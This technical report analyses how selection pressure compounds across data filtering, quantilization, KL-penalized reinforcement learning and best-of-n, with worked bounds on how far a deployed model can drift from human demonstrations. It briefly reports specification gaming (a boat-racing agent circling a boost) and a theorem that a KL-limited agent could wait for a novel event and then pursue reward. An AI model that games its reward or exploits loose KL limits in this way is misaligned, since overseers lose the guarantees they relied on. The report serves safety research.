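# How optimization adds up across data filtering, fine-tuning and best-of-n selection

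## The stages of selection and how each one's strength is measured

Many AI systems are first trained to imitate people and then optimized to score well on some measure of quality, usually at more than one stage. For example, suppose a company is building an assistant to answer customer questions. Its staff write several thousand answers, and the developers discard the weak ones and train a model to imitate the rest (behavior cloning). They then fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward comes from another model that predicts human ratings. When a customer asks a question, the system drafts sixteen answers, scores them, and sends the one with the highest score.

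The base distribution, D, is the distribution of answers that the staff produced before anyone discarded any. Each later step, called a stage, takes in one distribution over outputs and returns a more selected one. P0 is D, P1 is the distribution after one stage, and P2 is the distribution after two. A developer can set a modest limit on each stage and still not know how far the deployed system has moved from D. Working that out requires a measure of strength that applies to every stage.

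### Why a filter counts as optimization

Discarding weak training examples optimizes a model's behavior, as do reinforcement learning and picking the best of several drafts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes this filtering as a simple form of reinforcement learning via supervised learning, in which the model imitates only the demonstrations with a high return, meaning total reward. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show that if every kept example has reward 1 and every dropped example has reward 0, training on the kept examples maximizes a lower bound on expected reward, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes directly.

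Selection can also be part of training under another name. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded matches, describes an agent that imitates all the human games and then trains further on top-tier games only. The researchers called this last phase fine-tuning, but it acts as a filter on the distribution of play. They used it because a model trained on the top games alone had too few games to generalize well.

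A data filter can select as strongly as a reward, even if nobody thinks of it as one. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, describes a test in which researchers hid 35 benchmark questions, with answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four quality classifiers rank them all. The classifier behind DCLM, a large public web dataset, ranked every question from two of the three benchmarks in its top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would therefore make a leaked question from those benchmarks about 20 times as frequent in the training data, even if the developer never meant to select for it. The factor of 20 is one divided by the share kept, so it doesn't depend on the sample, and the classifier only determines which documents get the increase. The sample is small, and the Gaperon team's own classifier did not strongly favor benchmark questions.

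Stricter filtering can also make models worse, as too much optimization can. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on web text filtered with increasing strictness by a quality classifier. On most tasks with a clear trend, performance rose at first and then fell. Each training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text can't explain the drop. Gao speculated that the cause was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. On this account, the remaining documents scored well on the classifier without being good text. A supporting check found that book-like and medical text became scarcer under the stricter filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that, with a large enough model and enough training, using unfiltered text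 beat all five filters they tried. They offer a different explanation, that large models learn something useful even from poor text. They mainly measured how well a model predicts text, which has little to do with whether its outputs are safe.

### Why closeness to the demonstrators matters

The score at each stage is a proxy reward, which approximates what the designers want but leaves part of it out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Nobody had told the agent not to circle, but the rarity of circling among human players was evidence that something was wrong. A system that stays close to D makes use of that evidence.

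Jessica Taylor proved a guarantee based on this intuition in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in D by score and samples at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative frequencies. It copies the demonstrators when q = 1, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action a demonstrator might take. Carey's version ranks the recorded demonstrations and imitates the top q, which makes quantilizing the same operation as filtering by score.

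The proof takes one line. Let c(x) be any cost of action x that is never negative, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under D, so

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (D(x)/q)·c(x) = E_D[c] / q.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the demonstrators. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives limits of 10 times the demonstrators' cost for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the designer knows nothing about the cost.

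The bound comes from the cap on how much more likely any one action can become. If another system makes a single action t times as likely as D did, and all of the hidden cost lies on that action, the expected cost rises by a factor of exactly t, so no better bound exists. *When to use quantilization* points out that a system that chooses a single best action from a continuum has no bound, even if its objective includes a bonus for acting as people do. Taylor also proved that among all systems that respect a given cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score.

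Taylor's guarantee can fail if cost can be negative. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that half of the demonstrators' actions do hidden harm worth 10 and the other half do hidden good worth 10. The demonstrators' average is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could select exactly the harmful half, for a result of −10. Carey extended Taylor's theorem to hidden value with a known ceiling, and the extended bound gives exactly −10 in this case. If hidden value has no ceiling, there is no guarantee.

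A cap on harm also doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will do better than plain imitation. Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks with faulty proxy rewards. In all three, they beat a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy, which scored well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. Compared with imitation, quantilizers did clearly better on one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was video pinball, the only task of the three where the theory gives a guarantee.

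*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a more general doubt, that a quantilizer gains power only by giving up safety. At q = 0.1 the designer gets about 3.3 bits of selection and accepts up to ten times the expected harm of sampling from D, which is a poor trade. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with systems that don't start from a human distribution at all. That seems right, but it only helps if D is safe and the task needs only light selection. The second condition is harder to meet when several stages of selection are applied in a row.

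### Density ratio, KL divergence and max-divergence

The cap in Taylor's proof is on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is after a stage than before it. An example worked for this report shows how the other measures follow from this ratio. Suppose the staff's answers come in four kinds, and a stage changes their shares as follows.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after | Density ratio |
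|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Thorough | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Confident but invented | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

Max-divergence is the natural logarithm of the largest density ratio, here ln 4 = 1.39. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, and the average runs over the new distribution:

0.20·ln 0.4 + 0.30·ln 1 + 0.30·ln 2 + 0.20·ln 4 = 0.30.

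Both figures are in nats because they use natural logarithms; one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If only the invented answers do harm, the expected harm has quadrupled. The max-divergence reflects that full increase, whereas a KL divergence of 0.30 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.35.

KL divergence can be small even when a stage greatly increases the harm from a rare output. Suppose a stage raises the frequency of a harmful output from once in a million samples to once in a thousand, and lowers the probability of every other output by the same proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.006 nats, which most developers would read as no change, but the harm from that output is a thousand times greater. KL divergence is an average, so rare outputs have little effect on it, and one would expect behavior that people avoid to be among those rare outputs.

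van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out the family to which both measures belong. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, at order infinity it equals max-divergence, and it never decreases as the order goes up, since higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. So max-divergence is always at least as large as KL divergence.

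### The strength of each kind of stage

Each common stage has a formula for its strength. The figures below compare a stage's output with its own input, assuming that training reproduces the selected distribution exactly.

| Stage | Largest density ratio | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with acceptance rate a | 1/a | ln(1/a) |
| Quantilizer at top fraction q | 1/q | ln(1/q) |
| Best-of-n | at most n | at most ln n − (n−1)/n, with equality for continuous scores |
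| Exponential tilt of strength β, Gaussian score with standard deviation σ | no limit | (βσ)²/2 |

A filter's acceptance rate, a, is the share of examples it keeps. Each surviving example becomes 1/a times as likely and the rest drop to zero probability, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio has the same average and maximum over the surviving examples. van Erven and Harremoës's opening example shows that conditioning on an event of probability a gives a Rényi divergence of −ln a at every order. The same holds for a quantilizer, except that the KL divergence is slightly lower if the cutoff falls within a block of identical actions. Some filters, such as Gao's, keep a few low-scoring examples by chance, and for those the table gives upper limits.

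Filters in actual use are not weak by this measure. Mohri and colleagues reported the share of tokens that several standard filters keep from a raw web crawl, and the figures in nats are calculated here from those shares. A rule that a document must contain at least two common English words, such as "the" or "and", keeps 50.4% (0.69 nats). A filter against repetitive text keeps 45.3% (0.79 nats), and an English-language filter keeps 28.2% (1.27 nats). The full RefinedWeb recipe, which combines these with similar rules, keeps 13% (2.04 nats). DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and a quality classifier and keeps 2.1%, or 3.86 nats if each duplicate counts as a separate item. This makes DCLM-Baseline's filtering stronger than quantilizing at q = 0.1, and it happens before training begins.

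Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. An output's position u in the ranking of all possible outputs by score runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so the density ratio at u is the derivative, n·uⁿ⁻¹. This ratio equals n at the top of the ranking and falls steeply below it. With n = 16, an output with the median score becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Among winners, ln u averages −1/n, so the mean logarithm of the ratio is ln n − (n−1)/n.

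Researchers long quoted that formula as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is an upper bound, and a loose one when there are few possible outputs. Take two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better one almost every time, but this at most doubles that output's probability from one half, so the KL divergence stays below ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The error shrinks as each output becomes less likely. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, as one might expect of long answers from a language model, the paper's bound on the error at n = 16 is about 0.0005 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously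 and no two outputs have the same score.

A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as a simpler and almost equally good substitute for a quantilizer. The formulas support this for the worst case, since best-of-16 and a quantilizer at q = 1/16 both cap the density ratio at 16. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, compared with 2.77 for the quantilizer, because it favors high scorers gradually while the quantilizer cuts off everything below a threshold.

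The exponential tilt describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Developers who fine-tune a model against a reward r usually maximize the expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from a fixed policy, the anchor. In the first round of training, the anchor is the starting model. The exact optimum multiplies the anchor's probability for each output by exp(β·r) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty and a stronger tilt. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyzes a curation loop in which a model produces a pool of samples, a chooser picks one with odds that grow exponentially with its reward, and the model retrains on the picks. As the pool grows, the result also approaches an exponential tilt.

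If rewards under the anchor follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises the mean by βσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The formula that van Erven and Harremoës give for two Gaussians then yields a KL divergence of (βσ)²/2. The Rényi divergence of order α is α times as large, so it grows without limit as α increases, and the density ratio has no upper bound. At βσ = 2, the KL divergence is a moderate 2 nats, yet an output whose reward is five standard deviations above the anchor's mean becomes e⁸, or nearly 3,000, times as likely as under the anchor. A reward with a fixed maximum would bound the ratio, but Mroueh notes that most reward models have no maximum because their final layer can return any number. A developer who limits only KL divergence, as is common in reinforcement learning, may therefore get nothing close to Taylor's guarantee.

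### A running example

In an example pipeline with three stages and continuous scores, the developers first keep the better half of the demonstrations, so a = 0.5. They then quantilize the result at q = 0.1. One way to do this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which involves sampling from a model trained on that half, keeping the top tenth of the samples and training on those. When the system is used, it returns the best of 16 outputs.

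The three stages cap the density ratio at 2, 10 and 16, each relative to its own input distribution. Their KL divergences are ln 2 = 0.69, ln 10 = 2.30 and ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats. These figures are the same whether the stages share one score or use three different ones, because each stage is compared only with the distribution it received. Only the filter's figure is a distance from D, so the sum of 4.83 nats may not be how far the deployed system has moved from its human demonstrators.

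## Why worst-case cost limits multiply

In the running example, the caps of 2, 10 and 16 each compare a stage with its own input, but together they limit how far the deployed system can move from D. For any output x,

P3(x) ≤ 16·P2(x) ≤ 16·10·P1(x) ≤ 16·10·2·D(x) = 320·D(x).

Each step applies one stage's cap to the distribution the stage received. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the max-divergence from D is at most ln 2 + ln 10 + ln 16 = 5.77 nats.

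Taylor's one-line proof works for any distribution with a capped density ratio, so the expected value of any nonnegative hidden cost rises at most 320-fold. Setting the cost to 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest turns this into a limit on the probability of harm. A harm with probability one in a million under D then has probability at most 0.032%, or about one in 3,000, in the deployed system.

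The developer can use this limit without knowing anything about the three scores, and the order of the stages doesn't matter. But the caps must hold for each question separately. Suppose half the staff's answers concern billing and half concern product safety, and the filter keeps 90% of the billing answers and 10% of the safety answers. The overall acceptance rate is still 0.5, but a safety answer that survives becomes ten times as likely as before to be the reply to its question. For safety questions, the product is therefore 10 × 10 × 16 = 1,600.

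### When a pipeline reaches the full product

The limit is exact when every stage favors the same outputs. If all three stages rank by one score, the filter and the quantilizer together keep the top 5% of D and make each survivor 20 times as likely. Best-of-16 multiplies that by up to 16, reaching the full factor only for the very highest-scoring outputs. The combined ratio exceeds 160 only for the top 0.23% of D, but about 52% of deployed answers come from that group. If the one-in-a-million harmful answers are also the highest-scoring ones, as they would be if a flaw made the score reward them, their probability rises to 0.032%.

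The product can also be far higher than the actual increase. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, and harmful answers rank at the top on the quantilizer's score but look typical on the other two. The filter and best-of-16 then leave the harmful share unchanged, and the total increase is 10-fold. If the staff who filter the demonstrations remove every harmful answer, and the trained model reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, the harmful share falls to zero, because later stages can only multiply what the filter lets through. A designer who wants to claim a limit below 320 needs evidence about how harmful outputs score at each stage, which is hard to get for harms that nobody has thought of.

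Splitting the selection into stages can also lead to lower scores under the same cap. Taylor's optimality result implies that, for one score and a cap of 320, a single quantilizer at q = 1/320 scores at least as well as any pipeline. The three-stage pipeline's answers average 0.29% from the top of D's ranking, while the single quantilizer's average 0.16%. The difference comes from best-of-16, which favors high scorers only gradually.

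### What a KL total guarantees by itself

Suppose a developer knows only that the KL divergence of the deployed distribution from D is K = 4.83 nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gives a short proof of a limit on the probability of any event in terms of KL divergence. Let ε be the probability of harm under D and p its probability in the deployed system.

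The proof first sorts all outputs into two groups, harmful and harmless. Merging outputs can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so it can't increase the KL divergence:

p·ln(p/ε) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−ε)) ≤ K.

Next, p·ln p + (1−p)·ln(1−p) is never below −ln 2, its value at p = 0.5. The remaining term in 1−ε is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. This leaves p·ln(1/ε) − ln 2 ≤ K, or

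p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

For 4.83 nats and ε = 10⁻⁶, the limit is 5.52/13.82, or about 40%, which is 1,250 times the limit from the density ratios. A sharper proof would barely lower it, since solving the first inequality exactly gives 39.8%. A system that raised the probability of harm to that level and reduced the probability of every other output by the same factor would have a KL divergence of exactly 4.83 nats.

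| Probability of harm under D | Limit from a ratio cap of 320 | Limit from a KL total of 4.83 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 32% | 80% |
| One in a million | 0.032% | 40% |
| One in a billion | 0.000032% | 27% |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000032% | 20% |

The gap arises because the two measures depend differently on how rare a harm is to begin with. Under a ratio cap, a harm that starts a thousand times rarer has a maximum final probability a thousand times lower. Raising a harm's probability from ε to p requires a KL divergence of roughly p·ln(p/ε), so making ε a thousand times smaller adds only 6.9p nats. To guarantee 0.032% from KL divergence alone, a developer would have to keep the total below about 0.0015 nats, but the filter by itself uses 0.69 nats.

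Cohen, Bengio and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy, from which the limit is measured. With a limit of several nats, this holds only for extraordinarily unlikely outcomes. A limit of 4.83 nats guarantees that a harm stays below 1% only if its probability under D is at most about one in 10²¹². A particular long answer can easily be that improbable, but a whole category of bad behavior usually isn't.

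The cap of 320 also applies to the running example's pipeline, and it rules out 40% of the answers being harmful. The 40% matters to developers who have a KL figure but no cap, as is usual after reinforcement learning.

### How reinforcement learning breaks the chain

Suppose the developers replace the quantilizer with KL-penalized reinforcement learning, which produces an exponential tilt of the anchor. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the unreasonable effectiveness of greedy alignment methods*, bounds the density ratio between the tilted distribution and the anchor when rewards lie between −B and B. The ratio equals exp(β·r(x)) divided by the average of that factor under the anchor. The factor is at most exp(βB) and its average is at least exp(−βB), so the ratio is at most exp(2βB).

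For B = 1 and β = 10, that cap is e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. The pipeline's product is then roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which sets no useful limit on any harm more common than one in 16 billion. To match the quantilizer's cap of 10, the developers would have to lower β to about 1.15.

A designer who knows the anchor's average reward can set a somewhat lower limit. If that average is zero, the average of exp(β·r) is at least 1, because the exponential function is convex. The tilt's cap then falls to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the pipeline's cap falls to about 705,000. This limits the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to 70%.

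A pipeline can get close to that limit. In a hypothetical case, a faulty reward model gives harmful answers a reward of 1 and all other answers 0, and β is again 10. The filter misses the harmful answers, which doubles their share to two in a million. Reinforcement learning then raises the share to 4.2%. Best-of-16 with the same reward model returns a harmful answer whenever at least one of the sixteen drafts is harmful, which happens about half the time. The reinforcement learning stage multiplies the share of harmful answers about 21,000-fold, but its KL divergence is only 0.38 nats. The filter's is higher, so a developer who compared the stages by KL divergence would conclude that the filter was the bigger change.

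If rewards are unbounded, the tilt has no cap, and one uncapped stage removes the guarantee for the whole pipeline, however low the caps on the other stages are. Kang points out that the tilt can't give any probability to outputs that have zero probability under the anchor. This offers little protection when the anchor is a language model, since language models usually give almost any text some tiny probability.

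### The guarantee needs a ceiling on hidden value

The 320-fold limit is for hidden costs that are never negative. Carey's theorems cover hidden value of either sign. In that framework, true performance is the proxy reward U plus an unmodeled part I, and the demonstrators only have to be adequate on average, meaning that E_D[I] ≥ −k for some known k. If I can never exceed a ceiling c, then c − I is a cost that is never negative, and its average under D is at most c + k. A pipeline with a total cap of t raises this to at most t(c + k), so

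E[I] ≥ c − t(c + k) = −tk − (t−1)c.

Carey proves this for a single quantilizer, where t = 1/q. The proof uses only the cap, so it extends to a whole pipeline. When c = 0, the bound reduces to Taylor's guarantee. With t = 320, a ceiling of c = 1 and demonstrators whose hidden value averages zero, the system's hidden value could still average as low as −319. The guarantee is therefore not very useful unless the ceiling is low as well as known.

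For the customer-service assistant, a low ceiling seems reasonable. A wrong answer about wiring could injure someone, and it is hard to think of an answer that would do comparable good that the reward model misses entirely. A low ceiling is much less plausible for an agent whose actions have wide and lasting effects. A related limitation, according to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, is that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

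The theorems support a different choice when hidden value has a floor of −c but no ceiling. In that case, a system that maximizes the proxy gets at least the highest available U minus c, and imitation gets at least the demonstrators' average U minus k. Carey shows that no mixture of imitation and optimization can guarantee more than the better of these two, so a designer who trusts the floor should choose either pure imitation or pure optimization.

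If hidden value has no floor or ceiling, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy must make at least one action more common than it was under D and another less common. Hidden value could be terrible for the first action and wonderful for the second, yet cancel out among the demonstrators, so there is no limit to the possible loss. Even discarding 1% of the demonstrations removes the guarantee, so a cap of 1.01 is no safer in the worst case than a cap of 320.

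Even with a ceiling, the possible loss is unlimited if the system gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take. Imitation learning can introduce such actions before any optimization starts. In a minimal example from Cohen and colleagues, the imitator gives a small probability to an action the demonstrators never take, and the fine-tuned policy copies the imitator. The KL divergence of the demonstrators from the imitator, which training is meant to reduce, is tiny, and the divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the imitator is zero. But the density ratio of the fine-tuned policy to the demonstrators is infinite for that action, because the ratio of the imitator to the demonstrators has no finite cap.

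### Repeated decisions

The product of 320 applies to a single answer that goes through three stages. When a system makes many decisions, the caps also multiply across those decisions. The density ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios of its steps, each conditioned on the steps before it, so if each of m decisions has a cap of t, their joint cap is tᵐ.

This doesn't matter if each decision causes separate harm and the total harm is the sum. If the assistant answers 10,000 unrelated questions, the expected total is at most 320 times what the staff would have caused by answering the same questions.

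The power of m matters when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose damage occurs only if an agent makes the same risky choice five times in a row. If human demonstrators make that choice one time in ten, independently each time, they cause the damage once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer at q = 0.1 that ranks the risky choice first will make it every time, so the damage is certain. Each decision stays within its 10-fold cap, but the expected harm rises by a factor of 10⁵. This is one way to understand the caveat in Taylor's paper, also mentioned by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

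Caps also multiply within a single answer, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A cap of 1.1 on the density ratio of each token allows a ratio of about 13,800 over 100 tokens. The caps in the running example apply to whole answers, and a developer who wants to multiply caps across stages should state them at that level.

KL limits have a similar problem over a long deployment. Cohen and colleagues study an agent with a KL limit relative to an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every program consistent with the recorded human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each such program has a counterpart that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and pursues reward from then on. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the counterpart gets at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Past data can't reduce that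 ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. An agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore stays within about Δ bits of KL divergence from the imitator, even if no human would act that way.

Suppose the switch takes 200 bits, or 139 nats. According to the paper, the KL divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so an allowance of 4.83 nats per answer adds up to more than 139 nats after 29 answers. More training data hardly helps. The agent then has to wait for a more complicated event, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody could build, and current systems are, according to the paper, too weak to show the failure exactly. In the paper's experiment,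 fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning led to a bad but not catastrophic outcome.

For some repeated problems, a designer can avoid the power of m by limiting how much time the system spends in each state instead of what it does at each step. This works in a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose each state has a hidden cost, and the hidden cost of a run is the sum over the states it visits, with later visits counting for less. The expected hidden cost then depends only on the share of discounted time the system spends in each state. If no state's share is more than t times its share under the demonstrators, the expected hidden cost is at most t times theirs, however long the run.

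The designer can then look for the policy with the highest expected reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest of those ratios. When the environment is known, linear programming finds the best achievable value in polynomial time. Capping individual steps can't replace this penalty, because a small change in an early choice can lead to a state that the demonstrators almost never entered. The method also depends on how states are defined. It would detect the damage from five risky choices in a row only if the state included a count of them.

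## When per-stage KL figures add up and when they do not

The KL divergences of the running example's three stages sum to 4.83 nats, but the deployed system's KL divergence from D need not equal that sum. As *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) notes, KL divergence isn't a true distance, because it isn't symmetric and doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. The sum therefore isn't even an upper bound. Two stages of about 1 nat each can produce a system more than 200 nats from D, or one identical to D.

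### The cross-term

Suppose one stage turns P0 into P1 and the next turns P1 into P2. For any output, the density ratio from start to finish is the product of the two stage ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Averaging over the outputs of P2 gives

KL(P2‖P0) = E_P2[ln(P2/P1)] + E_P2[ln(P1/P0)].

The term with P2/P1 is the later stage's KL divergence. The term with P1/P0 looks like KL(P1‖P0), but it averages over P2 where KL(P1‖P0) averages over P1. Separating out the difference gives

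KL(P2‖P0) = KL(P2‖P1) + KL(P1‖P0) + cross-term,

cross-term = E_P2[ln(P1/P0)] − E_P1[ln(P1/P0)].

ln(P1/P0) is positive for outputs the earlier stage made more common and negative for outputs it made rarer. The cross-term is the average of this quantity under P2 minus its average under P1. If the later stage pushes further toward outputs the earlier stage favored, the cross-term is positive and the total KL exceeds the sum of the per-stage figures. The cross-term is negative if the later stage pushes back.

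The four kinds of customer-service answer from the earlier example can show both signs. The table, calculated for this report, adds two possible second stages to the one already described.

| Kind of answer | Under D | After stage 1 | After a second stage that favors the same kinds | After a second stage that removes invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
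| Thorough | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Confident but invented | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

Stage 1 has a KL divergence of 0.302 nats. If the second stage favors the same kinds of answer, its KL divergence is 0.162 nats and the cross-term is 0.415, so the total is 0.879 nats, almost twice the sum of the two stages' KL divergences. If the second stage removes the invented answers, its KL divergence is 0.223 nats and the cross-term is −0.271. The total is then 0.254 nats, so the system is closer to D than it was after stage 1.

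Developers who measure KL divergence from the starting model after every stage get the total directly. The change from one reading to the next is the new stage's KL divergence plus its cross-term. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports such readings for a four-billion-parameter Qwen language model trained on four tasks in a row. One set of runs used evolution strategies, which perturb a model's weights at random and move toward the perturbations that score well. In those runs, the average reading on prompts from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, was 0.206 after training on the puzzle. Training on a different task, mathematics problems, then more than doubled it to 0.436. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the same mathematics stage raised the Countdown reading only from 0.376 to 0.420.

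On science prompts, the average KL reading under evolution strategies fell from 2.541 to 2.013 during the last stage. A stage's own KL divergence can't be negative, so a real fall would require a negative cross-term. But the fall may be noise, because the three runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.390 and 1.781.

### A hard filter placed first adds exactly

For a hard filter with acceptance rate a, ln(P1/P0) equals ln(1/a) for every sample that passes. If later stages only select among those samples, the average of ln(P1/P0) stays at ln(1/a), so the cross-term is zero whatever scores those stages use.

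In the running example, the filter comes first, so the deployed system's KL divergence from D is ln 2 plus its KL divergence from the filtered demonstrations. The quantilizer is also a hard filter and comes first among the remaining stages, so its ln 10 adds exactly too. Best-of-16 adds 1.84 nats. The total is therefore exactly the sum of the three figures, 4.83 nats, whether the system's three scores agree, conflict or are unrelated.

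The filtered distribution F is also the closest one to D, in KL divergence, that produces only accepted outputs. For any other distribution P over accepted outputs, KL(P‖D) equals ln(1/a) nats plus KL(P‖F). This is a special case of a theorem that van Erven and Harremoës call the Pythagorean inequality. If P* is the closest distribution to Q in a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members), then KL(P‖Q) is at least KL(P‖P*) + KL(P*‖Q) for every other member P. For a hard filter, the two sides are equal.

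The exact result has three conditions, one of which is that the filter must come first. In the table above, the stage that removed the invented answers was also a hard filter, but it came second and had a cross-term of −0.271.

The filter must also be strict for the per-stage figures to add up. If it keeps 90% of the better half of the demonstrations and 10% of the worse half, its KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 then uses the same score, everything it selects comes from the better half, where the filter's density ratio is 1.8. The total KL divergence is ln(1.8/0.1) = ln 18 = 2.89 nats, which is 0.22 nats more than the sum of the two stages' figures.

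Finally, the filter's figure must be correct for each question. The filter in the earlier example keeps 90% of the billing answers and 10% of the safety answers. Using its overall acceptance rate of 0.5 would give 0.69 nats, but if customers ask the two kinds of question equally often, the average over questions is half of ln(1/0.9) plus half of ln 10, or 1.20 nats. The stages still add exactly, but the pipeline's total is 5.34 nats instead of 4.83.

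### Changing the order can change the total

Take only the quantilizer at q = 0.1 and best-of-16, both with the same continuous score. Their stage figures are 2.30 and 1.84 nats in either order, and in either order the density ratio reaches 160 at the top of the ranking. The totals, calculated here, are different:

| Order | Sum of stage figures | Cross-term | Total | Average distance from the top of the ranking |
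|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilize, then best-of-16 | 4.14 | 0 | 4.14 | 0.59% |
| Best-of-16, then quantilize | 4.14 | 0.89 | 5.03 | 0.32% |

The per-stage KL figures add exactly when quantilizing comes first, because a quantilizer is a hard filter that raises the probability of every output it keeps by the same factor. They do not add exactly in the reverse order, for example if a developer generates training data by keeping the best of 16 drafts for each question and then trains only on the top tenth of the kept drafts. Best-of-16 gives an output at rank u a density ratio of 16u¹⁵, which varies among the kept drafts, and the quantilizer picks those with the highest ratios.

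For a best-of-16 winner, u¹⁶ is uniform between 0 and 1, so ln(u¹⁶) averages −1 over all winners. Over the top tenth, where u¹⁶ runs from 0.9 to 1, it averages −0.052. Since ln(P1/P0) = ln 16 + (15/16)·ln(u¹⁶), the average of ln(P1/P0) is (15/16) × 0.948 = 0.89 nats higher over the top tenth than over all winners, and this difference is the cross-term.

The extra KL divergence comes with higher scores. Best-of-16 followed by quantilizing does almost as well as a single quantilizer at q = 1/160, which averages 0.31% from the top with a KL divergence of 5.08 nats. A developer who looked only at the per-stage KL figures, or only at the cap of 160, would see no difference between the two orders.

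Order matters here because both stages select by rank, and an output's rank depends on the other outputs in the pool. The final distribution is the same in any order if every stage multiplies each output's probability by a fixed weight and rescales. Exponential tilts with fixed rewards and strengths do this, as do filters with a fixed pass mark. Each stage's KL figure may still change with the order.

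Order also matters when a stage trains on the model's own outputs, because earlier stages change that data. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples and two methods that train on the model's own outputs: reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's outputs. In the experiments, reinforcement learning could produce a much stronger student and yet make later distillation harmful. Models that had reached the same accuracy by fine-tuning and by distillation also responded very differently to later reinforcement learning. These comparisons concern ability, not KL divergence, but they give reason to doubt that a stage has the same effect wherever it comes in a pipeline.

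### Best-of-n applied twice

*BOND* (2024) presents a method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs. The method uses the fact that applying best-of-n twice is equivalent to applying best-of-n² once. More generally, best-of-n followed by best-of-m on the same score is equivalent to best-of-nm. The winner of n draws falls below the u-quantile of the original scores with probability uⁿ. The best of m such winners falls below it only if all m do, which has probability uⁿᵐ.

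For continuous scores, the total KL divergence is therefore ln(nm) − 1 + 1/(nm). Subtracting the two stage figures leaves

cross-term = (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m).

The cross-term is always positive and below 1 nat. Applying best-of-4 twice gives 0.64 nats per stage, which sum to 1.27. The total is 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, and the difference is the cross-term, (3/4)² = 0.56. The cross-term is proportionally largest when both stages are weak. For best-of-2 applied twice, the stages sum to 0.39 nats, but the total is 0.64.

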